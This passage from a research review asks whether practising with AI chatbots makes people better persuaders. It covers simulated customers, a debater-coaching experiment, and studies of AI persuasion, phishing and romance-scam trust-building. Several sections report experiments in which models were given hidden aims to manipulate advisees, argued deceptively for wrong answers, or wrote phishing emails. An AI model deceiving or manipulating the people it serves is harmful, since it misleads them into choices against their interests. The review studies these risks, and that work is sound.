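This comparison may understate the problem, because the people were acting too. As Chen objects, someone paid to play a customer who wants a refund can't decide that the refund isn't worth the trouble. The real matchmaking customers, by contrast, were deciding whether to spend their own money. After a neutral question from the sales agent, simulated customers considered buying about as often as real ones (5% and 4% of replies). When the agent pressed for a sale, 19% of real replies showed resistance, compared with 11% of simulated ones. That difference is only just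 significant, but it suggests that simulated customers are least realistic when pressed to buy, the situation a salesperson most needs to practise.

### Where the agreeableness comes from

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it further to give answers that people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) cites research that traces sycophancy to this second stage. According to the matchmaking study, the training material also contains few examples of people losing interest. A model told to play a bored customer therefore has little to imitate.

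Better instructions don't reliably solve this. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. The researchers tried asking for short messages and supplying real examples, but software could still easily tell the simulated conversations from real ones. They closed the gap only by changing the model itself. In a small test by Zhou and colleagues, instructions that described the known faults made some behaviours more realistic and others less so, and the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A fundraiser who tells her chatbot to be tougher may therefore get a partner that is unrealistic in a different way.

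### Resisting the wrong things

Some newer models argue more than people do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) found 1,777 cases in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, where the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Models playing the user then wrote the next message, and Huang compared it with what the real user had written. The table shows how often the models and the real users disputed what the chatbot had said or insisted on their own position.

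| | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

GPT-6 Luna is an example of a partner that reacts alike to different treatment. Opus distinguished between challenge and endorsement about as well as real users did but pushed back far too often. (Huang tested the Claude models on only about 200 conversations.)

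Luna's responses depended mainly on whether the chatbot was correct. When the chatbot endorsed a mistaken opinion, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users, so it often argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. Someone who practised on Luna would learn to get the facts right, but not how people react to being contradicted or flattered. A dishonest learner might find Luna harder to fool than a real person, at least with claims it can identify as false.

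These results are tentative because the challenges and endorsements came from different conversations on different topics, and a model labelled the replies. When Huang used two other models as judges, one model's labels showed almost no difference between Luna and real users in how much they responded to a challenge.

Both Huang and the matchmaking study tested one message at a time, each following a real conversation, so they can't show whether a simulated person stays consistent or whether small errors build up over a long practice session.

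### Whether models change their minds as people do

On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and GPT-5.5 was the most accurate.

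People and models agreed on some things, such as finding longer replies more persuasive. But replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of the people but, on average, 24% of the models. This comparison is uncertain because only about 1% of replies were of that kind.

The low accuracy doesn't prove that the models are poor imitations of people in general. How a poster reacts depends on many things that aren't in the post. Another person might have done little better at predicting the reaction, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

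A test of whether playing the role makes a model easier to persuade found that all eight models accepted fewer replies as outside observers than in the role. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of judgements that wrongly accepted a reply fell from 38% in the role to 9% as an observer, but the share that wrongly rejected one rose from 8% to 38%. A learner who asks the chatbot to drop the role and assess an attempt may therefore get a stricter verdict that is no more accurate.

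*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain who read Reddit comments on three topics. The models' stated views changed more often than the people's did, but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to rank the comments by how convincing they were. Someone practising on a chatbot that responds this way would get a little encouragement for almost any argument.

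#### Targets that believe whatever they hear

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated targets by comparing five leading models with a deliberately useless persuader, which only repeated that a claim was true or false. When an ordinary model played the target, the useless persuader ranked second of the six. In one conversation it moved the target's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments had moved it by less than one point.

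Moore and colleagues also built a target that stores several related beliefs as numbers. It breaks each message into arguments and adjusts the beliefs by a fixed rule before writing a reply. Against this target, the useless persuader came last. A model acting as judge rated the new target's conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100), compared with 65 for the ordinary model. However, the new target was barely better than the ordinary model at predicting what particular people would end up believing. The researchers also assumed that mere repetition would fail on people, without testing it.

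When people's beliefs were tracked during conversations with GPT-5, about half of the people hardly changed their views. The others changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partly back. A fundraiser who practised on a partner that moved steadily towards agreement would be unprepared for either group.

#### Judging an attempt afterwards

Even if a chatbot is a poor target, it might still be able to judge whether a conversation worked. In Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues' *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim. Four models then read the transcripts and predicted how far each person's belief had shifted on a 100-point scale.

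The models' predictions correlated moderately with the real shifts in belief (0.38 to 0.46), so they gave some indication of which conversations had moved people more. But even the most accurate model was wrong by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 for predicting that nobody had changed their mind. The results from software that looked for manipulative tactics had almost no relation to how far beliefs moved. Feedback that only checks whether a learner used a recommended tactic may therefore reveal little about whether the tactic worked.

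### Realistic for whom?

A simulated partner can also be more realistic for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how often an AI agent succeeded at online shopping tasks when the customer was a person in the United States, India, Kenya or Nigeria and when GPT-4o played the customer.

The two success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the difference was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for Indians. The researchers did not tell the simulated customer to resemble any of these groups, so the results show how realistic the default character is. The results also come from shopping tasks, and the gaps might be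 larger or smaller for persuasion. Still, someone who practised only on the default character would probably be less prepared for people unlike it.

### The case for an imperfect partner

Practice can still be useful despite these faults. Models differ so much in Huang's results that a failure by one is weak evidence about another, and some newer ones respond to being challenged much as people do. Extra training on real conversations also helped in Suh and colleagues' work and in *AutoSim*, although the four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested were no better than general ones.

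Carefully designed characters can resist more convincingly. *PatientAct* (2026) describes simulated therapy clients based on psychological theory. Human raters scored their resistance 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale than the best earlier system's. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) trains a model to reason about a client's motives before it resists. Counsellors who used an early version of SimPatient in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) found the patients realistic and became more confident, but they too wanted the patients to show more resistance and more mixed feelings.

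*The Average Patient* (2026) points out that researchers mostly evaluate simulated patients by asking experts whether a conversation looks plausible, without comparing the answers with those of real patients. A simulated patient can seem plausible and still respond to different things than a real patient would.

Practising with several characters might make up for the faults of any one. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated courts that weighed evidence with various human biases, such as clinging to a first impression. AI persuaders that trained on a mixture of these courts changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that trained only on a perfectly rational one. But the researchers tested the persuaders on another model, GPT-5-mini, so it is unclear whether the advantage would carry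 over to people.

Speaking aloud could also make practice more realistic, because the learner has to answer promptly and control their tone. These comparisons used written messages from the simulated people, so they can't show how much a voice would add. A voice alone would not stop a model from giving in too easily.

Even a chatbot that imitates a real person poorly might make people less nervous. If a fundraiser is too anxious to approach anyone, any rehearsal that gets her to start will help her raise more money. But in the workplace negotiation study, practising with an AI boss reduced fear hardly more than reading a handbook did, so she may not need a simulated partner to become less anxious. An agreeable chatbot could also give her confidence that she loses after the first few refusals.

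### Roles that a chatbot may refuse

Companies train their assistants to refuse some harmful requests, which can prevent someone from openly rehearsing a fraud or the grooming of a child. It is unclear how consistently they refuse. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models could be steered into unethical persuasion, and in their own experiment GPT-4o followed instructions to pursue hidden aims that could harm the people it was advising. (They excluded illegal and extreme harms.)

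In that work the model played the manipulator, whereas in rehearsal it plays the target. None of these comparisons tested whether a model is more or less willing to play a victim than a fraudster. Refusals probably hinder practice for openly criminal conversations more than practice in winning trust or answering objections, because counsellors and fundraisers need those skills too.

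## Experiments that coached human persuaders with AI

None of the trials of AI practice partners tested whether learners could change a real person's mind. Only one published study appears to have tested this after coaching people with a modern language model. Hackenburg and colleagues released it in June 2026 and later revised it. The study compared human and AI persuaders, and coaching was a small part of it. The gain from coaching was small enough to be due to chance.

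### Arguing with strangers

Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 targets between October 2025 and May 2026. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable comparison afterwards.

Three of the experiments were about politics and used ten British policies, each with a drawback, such as keeping the monarchy even though it costs taxpayers money. Each target rated one policy on three scales from 0 to 100, and the average was their level of agreement. A website then randomly assigned the target to talk with a persuader or, as a control, with ChatGPT-4o about something neutral. Afterwards the target rated the policy again. Ratings can change a little even when nobody argues, so the researchers counted only the shift beyond the control group's.

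Persuader and target took turns typing, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the targets whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The website blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. The results therefore measure unaided skill, which is what a study of rehearsal needs to measure.

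| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement, pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| 87 tournament winners | Four days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
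| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | About 8 more paid hours, with the coaching tool | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |
| AI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | about 13.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed for three weeks to change strangers' minds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also chose the ten issues.

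The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the tournament winners. Their experience was in fundraising, whereas here they had to argue about policy by text, so the result may not mean that long experience of trial and error teaches people little about persuasion.

The differences between the groups don't isolate the effect of talent or training either. The tournament winners moved people 2.5 points more than random laypeople did, but they also earned twice the hourly rate, knew the issues in advance and received a bonus based on how persuasive they were.

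### Eight hours with the AI that won

Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back, because people have become better at board games after exposure to AI systems that beat them. The 43 who returned spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had followed. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, see how far the target's opinion had moved in each, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Each debater had about five practice conversations with the AI. They then argued the same issues with real targets, for the same prizes.

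The debaters changed how they argued. Their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable factual claims, about 4.6 per conversation instead of 3. But their effect on targets rose by only 1.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval -0.5 to 2.5, p = 0.20). Similarly, the interviewers who trained on child avatars asked better questions but did not clearly get more of the truth.

### How large a gain the study could have missed

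The top of the interval, a gain of 2.5 points, would be 30% of the debaters' effect before coaching. Judging by the interval's width, the experiment had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of 2.1 points, or a quarter of that effect. So it could easily have missed an improvement that would matter to a campaign or a fraud operation with thousands of targets.

The experiment also had no randomised control group of debaters who came back without coaching. The returning debaters had already argued with about 20 targets and had more time to study the issues, so they might have improved without the tool. But the targets may have been harder to persuade the second time, which would hide a benefit.

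The AI took part in both rounds, so its results offer a rough check on this. Its lead over the debaters shrank by 1.9 points, from 6.0 to 4.1, but the debaters improved by only 1.0, so the AI must have done slightly worse in the second round. If that was because the targets were harder to persuade, coaching may have improved the debaters' results by nearly 2 points. However, another estimate in the same paper puts the AI's original lead at 4.6 points, which would mean the lead fell by only half a point.

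Losing 13 debaters is probably a smaller problem. The debaters differed so little in persuasiveness that removing a quarter of them would hardly have changed the average, although those who returned may have been more eager to learn.

A more important limitation is that the debaters hardly practised the task they were tested on. The AI was mainly an opponent and an example to copy, and did not play an undecided voter for them to win over. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether practising on a simulated target works.

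The feedback may also have been hard to use. Debaters could see from the marks how far each target had moved, but not why. A target's shift depends on that person's interest and stubbornness as well as on the arguments, so a debater with about 18 marked conversations would have struggled to tell whether a target moved because the argument was good or because that person was easy to persuade. In the research on interviewing children, outcome feedback alone had no clear effect.

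The AI's alternative replies did provide examples, which had helped those interviewers. But the AI's messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters' first-round messages, and the debaters had no time to follow much of the advice they saw.

Finally, the debaters averaged almost nine years of competition experience and may have had little left to learn. Beginners have more room to improve, but the random laypeople did not get the tool. Even if the debaters had clearly improved, the experiment could not have shown whether the tool helped more than other training, because no group spent the same eight hours with a human coach or a book.

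### How little persuaders differ

The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person was. Each persuader had about 20 conversations, so one could look very persuasive just by meeting agreeable targets. The statistical model therefore pulls each person's score towards the group average, more strongly when the data are noisier.

None of the 318 resulting scores, which include separate ones for debaters before and after coaching, was as high as the AI's average. The highest, from a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below that average. The pull towards the average does not explain why people scored lower than the AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without it, three scores were significantly higher than the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so they would expect by chance.

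Across the groups, individual persuaders' true effects had an estimated standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Using their model, the researchers detected no differences among the debaters, so they used 0.7 as a cautious substitute. On that assumption, a debater more persuasive than 84% of the others would shift opinions by about 9.0 points instead of the average 8.3. Tournament winners seem to have varied more. The paper puts the chance that a new tournament winner would beat the AI at 0.09%, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points.

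Practice may add little skill if gifted persuaders are barely better than average ones, but a small spread within a group doesn't show that training is useless. The debaters had all trained hard, worked on the same issues and had the same incentives, which may have made them similarly persuasive. The gap between laypeople and debaters was 3.6 points, several times the typical difference within a group, although pay, preparation and the choice of issues explain an unknown part of it.

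The task may also have masked differences between persuaders that matter in other settings. A 14-minute written argument about pensions gives people little chance to stand out by their voice, their patience or their sense of when to ask for something. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might be more persuasive face to face, or with an audience that already knows and trusts them. Someone who has spent weeks winning a victim's trust has that kind of audience.

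### An AI at human speed

The researchers slowed the AI down to find out why it was ahead. In the second round, some targets talked to an AI that waited about 92 seconds before replying and wrote about 51 words at a time, much like the debaters.

The models did not reliably keep to a requested length, so the researchers adjusted the request every day to bring the overall average to the target. For example, if the target was 51 words and an AI had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, they would request (51 - 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, for the rest.

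The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary one and tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6). Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes this experiment as adding boosts for the humans and handicaps for the AI until they matched. That objection is fair if the question is whether the AI or the debaters are more persuasive. But the slowed AI is the better standard for people who rehearse with chatbots, because they must later type or speak at human speed.

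By that standard, the coached debaters were already as good as the AI they were learning from, which may explain why they gained so little. An ordinary person would have more to gain, since the slowed AI moved targets by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as the random laypeople did. This suggests that a beginner could in principle double their effect without typing faster, but it doesn't suggest that a few evenings with a chatbot would be enough.

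#### Is it the number of facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it delivers. The ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Targets' ratings also fit this explanation. The slowed AI scored about 12 points lower on strength of argument and on how much targets had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on making them feel understood and on being enjoyable.

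This would make the coaching result less surprising. The researchers assume in their chart that equal percentage increases in the number of claims have the same effect. The AI gained 4.2 points when it went from 12 claims to 37, so on that assumption a debater would gain about 1.6 points from a 54% increase. That is well within the interval around the observed gain of 1.0, and too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

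But the explanation doesn't account for why the coached debaters tied with the slowed AI. The debaters made fewer than half as many claims, so by the same calculation they should have been more than 3 points behind. They must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better claims or responding more closely to what the target had said. The strong overall correlation also comes from only a handful of group averages, and groups that made more claims generally wrote more. Slowing the AI reduced its words, speed and claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

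If volume is most of the AI's advantage, practice is a poor way to acquire it. A person can't learn to write 300 words in a second, but could have an AI write the messages. The debate experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about live assistance and automation than about practice.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), finds the role of facts reassuring because it means people can be persuaded only of what someone can reasonably claim. The experiment only partly supports that view, since a checkable claim can still be false. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. Fraud victims also often cannot check what they are told.

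#### Facts and listening

The importance of information also raises doubts about whether the counselling trials, which taught people to listen and show empathy, would make anyone more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a large study in which adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. If that holds generally, a person could become a much better listener on CARE or Lend an Ear without getting better at changing people's minds about pensions. Listening may matter more when the aim is to win someone's confidence over weeks, but the study did not test that.

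### Asking for money

The fourth experiment used the donation test described earlier. It is the closest to fundraising or fraud because targets had to give up money. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

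In the June version of the paper, the AI increased the share of the £1 bonus that targets donated by 17.2 percentage points over the control conversation, while the canvassers increased it by 6.4 points (6.6 in the revised version). The share of targets who gave something was 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13p more on average.

The researchers asked targets about seven ways of encouraging donations. Targets rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only one. The differences were biggest for getting people to make a concrete plan to give and building up from smaller commitments. These ratings don't show which approach produced the donations, since people who have just given generously may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

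No canvasser received coaching, so the experiment can't show whether practising with an AI would have helped them. The coaching result on policy is an uncertain guide, because in earlier work by some of the same researchers, an AI's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on actions. In that work, conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. A fundraiser who learned to use more facts, as the debaters did, might therefore collect no more money.

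The amounts were also tiny. Linch points out that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. The targets were giving away a bonus they had just received, not their savings.

### What was left months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the targets to a follow-up survey, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the others. The shifts in opinion had shrunk substantially, whether a human or an AI had produced them. Targets from the donation experiment received another £1 bonus, and those who had talked to a persuader no longer gave detectably more than those who had not. The researchers had not registered this survey in advance.

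Whether the persuasive effect fades matters a great deal to a political campaign but less to a swindler, who needs the victim to believe him only until the payment goes through. Grooming and romance fraud need lasting influence, but they also involve repeated contact, which could renew the effect before it fades. The experiments tested one conversation per issue, and the researchers suggest studying repeated conversations in future work.

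The survey followed only the targets. Nobody tested whether the debaters still made more claims a few months after the coaching, so the study doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

The researchers have published their data but not most of the conversations, which often contain personal details. The AI Security Institute's policy also bars sharing them with outsiders, partly because conversations marked with their persuasive effect could help someone train a more persuasive AI. The debaters studied the same kind of marked conversations with little clear benefit, but a model can learn from thousands at once, which makes it easier to find a pattern that one person's conversations would not reveal.

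### Other attempts to train persuaders

Debaters already practise with AI outside the laboratory. According to *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an essay by a former competitor who also coaches and judges, debaters use chatbots to prepare arguments, and someone has offered free feedback from a chatbot trained on one judge's decisions from about 40 debates. Competitors then have to speak without help, and the world championships are introducing a ban on all electronic devices during rounds.

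According to the essay, no published research shows whether debaters' unaided reasoning improves as a result. The coach noticed nothing unusual in the debates themselves but found that some learners, especially children, recited obvious AI phrases word for word. The essay also repeats an argument that players of the board game Go improved mainly by memorising the AI's opening moves, and that their play after about move 60 is no better than before. If that is right, the board-game evidence behind the debate coaching is less encouraging than it looks, because in a conversation the other person can make a memorised opening useless with their first reply.

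*PolyDebate* (Yin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which learners debate an AI opponent one to one, use cards that represent persuasive strategies, and receive feedback on their delivery as well as their arguments. Its four studies examined the quality of the opponent, the coverage of the evaluation, the AI judge's feedback and users' impressions, but none shows whether playing the game makes people more convincing to a human audience.

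#### Practice at writing a persuasive letter

The closest randomised comparison comes from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), a study of cover letters, which people write to persuade an employer to offer an interview. In one experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of good professional writing. Some then practised on a letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to the principles, others practised without the tool, and a third group did not practise. Everyone then improved a new letter without help.

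People who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (Cohen's d = 0.38). The advantage was just as large the next day (d = 0.41), even though they had put in less effort. A day later, those who had practised alone were no better than those who had not practised at all. This is consistent with the counselling and empathy trials, in which practice without feedback had little effect.

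The effect on readers was smaller than the effect on raters' scores, which were based on the same five principles that the tool applied. Lira and colleagues showed other people pairs of letters and asked which applicant they would rather interview. These readers chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50% of the time. A difference of four percentage points could still be valuable to someone sending out many applications.

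A second experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the tool with realistic alternatives, which makes it a better measure of uplift than the debate study. One group received personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience, and another could search Google for examples and tips. The AI group followed the principles better than both (d = 0.20 and 0.46). But on the outcome that matters to applicants, whether readers wanted to interview them, the AI group did no better than the editor group (51% each) and about 4 percentage points better than the Google group (47%).

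In the last experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised, with no conversation or further writing, improved as much as those who practised with the tool. Someone writing a cover letter doesn't have to answer a suspicious reader's questions, so the result may not carry over to conversation. Still, if most of the benefit comes from seeing examples, a learner could get it from a collection of good ones, without a simulated partner.

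## Experiments in which the AI does the persuading

In most persuasion experiments, the AI talks to the targets itself, and no human practises persuading anyone. These experiments show which techniques change minds, and therefore which might be worth practising, but they can't show whether practice works. It is also unclear why anyone who can have an AI do the persuading would practise.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

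The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 707 political issues and 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for one side of an issue, and the researchers measured the shift in opinion much as in the debate experiments.

Reading a single message shifted opinions about two-thirds as much as having a conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted them by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with GPT-4o shifted them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. If the same is true of human persuaders, a fundraiser may gain more from preparing a good case than from practising replies to objections.

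The table shows how much some other changes added to the models' effect.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, pp |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of several draft replies, using a second model trained to predict what persuades people (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the target | 0.4 |

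Chatbots were less persuasive when told to use some techniques that campaigners learn than when simply told to be persuasive. These techniques included deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, and moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values. But the researchers caution that these techniques may suit humans better, for example because people may see AI as less empathic. A person could therefore still benefit from practising a technique that works poorly for a chatbot.

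When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations of model and instructions did tend to be less accurate, but this was probably because they made so many claims, not because false claims are more persuasive. This is little comfort about fraud, because a fraudster cannot make a case from true facts as a political campaigner can.

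#### Knowing the target

A smaller study seemed to show that personal information matters a great deal. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents could see the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

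When GPT-4 had this personal information, the odds that people moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the information than without it, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* reporting that this difference was not significant (p = 0.07 instead of 0.04). The study therefore does not establish that personal information gave GPT-4 its advantage.

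Human opponents who had the same information did no better than those without it. They hadn't been trained to use it, so practice might have helped. But the much larger 2025 study suggests there is little to gain, at least from using basic facts about a stranger in an argument about politics.

### Arguing for the wrong answer

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a quiz, because many political questions have no correct answer, which makes it hard to tell honest persuasion from deception. In the quiz, 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions for money. Some worked alone. Others exchanged messages with a persuader, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right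 or the wrong answer to each question.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Deceptive humans lowered the score by about 8 percentage points and Claude by about 15. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, did significantly better than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment.

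Neither experiment shows how well a practised liar would do. The human persuaders were ordinary members of an online survey panel, and they wrote about 14 words per question while Claude wrote 70. Claude also used more words that express complete certainty, which may explain part of its advantage. A person could probably learn to write more and sound surer without practising on a simulated partner.

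Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, while the humans were as persuasive at the end as at the start. Claude became less persuasive mainly when it argued for wrong answers. People followed its advice 73% of the time before they had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, and 60% of the time afterwards. There was no such drop with human persuaders.

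A human deceiver might therefore stay convincing to the same victim for longer than an AI, which would make practice more valuable for long frauds. But Claude was still about 4 points ahead on the tenth question. A quiz also gives people ten chances to catch the persuader out, whereas someone building a false friendship may go weeks without saying anything the victim can check.

### Manipulative tactics and their effect

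Someone rehearsing a fraud might want to practise manipulative tactics, such as making the other person feel guilty. A Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues measured separately how often an AI used such tactics and how much it influenced people. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive.

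In the policy conversations, a second model classified 30.3% of Gemini's replies as containing a manipulative tactic when Gemini was instructed to use such tactics, and 8.8% when it was not. But the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's opinions or actions. In the conversations about investments and those about supplements, the version told to manipulate did better on one measure per topic and no better on the rest.

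Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other people or raised doubts about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

The effects also varied by topic and country. Compared with reading slanted cards, talking to Gemini had the largest effect on investment decisions and the smallest on choices of supplement. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. A technique that a person learned on one topic or in one country might likewise work less well elsewhere.

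Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also found little benefit from adding tactics. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, and an AI adviser to discuss them with. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option 13% of the time with a neutral adviser and 42% of the time with one that had a hidden aim. Supplying the second adviser with a set of established psychological tactics left the figure at 42%. The pattern was similar for purchases, where both manipulative advisers produced about 60% harmful switches. (The paper gives the neutral adviser's figure as 36% in one place and 28% in another.)

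These results give people learning to influence others another reason to distrust feedback that merely counts tactics. They also suggest that people who have an AI do the persuading need little expertise, because a model given a goal generates its own tactics.

### Phishing emails

Phishing messages pose as legitimate to get people to click a link or reveal information such as a password, and AI has caught up with skilled humans at writing them. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails that followed an expert method drew far more clicks than emails by GPT. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the two kinds did equally well. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a communications professional in a much larger test on the staff of an American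 university.

| Share of recipients who clicked | Recipients | Skilled human | AI | Generic email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 69–79% | 30–44% | 19–28% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability* | 101 | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 | 10.9% | 12.2% | not tested |

The tie in the second study is imprecise because each group had only about 25 people, so a true gap of 25 percentage points in either direction would not be surprising. The AI had also searched the web for information about each recipient, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. Click rates were probably high because the participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails.

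The university test is more realistic, since it was part of the institution's normal security exercises. GPT-4's 1.2-point lead falls just short of significance. The lead came mostly from one of the three topics, for which each side wrote a single email, so GPT-4 may just have written one good email.

The apparent sender mattered much more than the author. About 21.5% of staff clicked when the email seemed to come from their own supervisor, whoever had written it, compared with fewer than 5% when it seemed to come from a colleague they didn't know. (The emails were also about different subjects, which may explain part of the gap.)

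Accurate knowledge of the target helps too. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working Americans AI-written emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. The odds that people said they would click rose by 28% with each added level, roughly doubling from lowest to highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants also knew the emails were fake, and people who say they would click may not actually do so.

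These studies leave little role for rehearsal. A fraudster can send an AI's email exactly as written. A trusted name and correct details increased clicks the most, and neither is a conversational skill.

### A week of friendly messages

Romance-baiting requires much more conversation, because the fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building stage without the romance or the theft. For seven days, 22 people texted with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training in fraudsters' methods.

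Participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About 10 people (46%) did so for the AI and about 4 (18%) for the human. Some participants briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided they were not.

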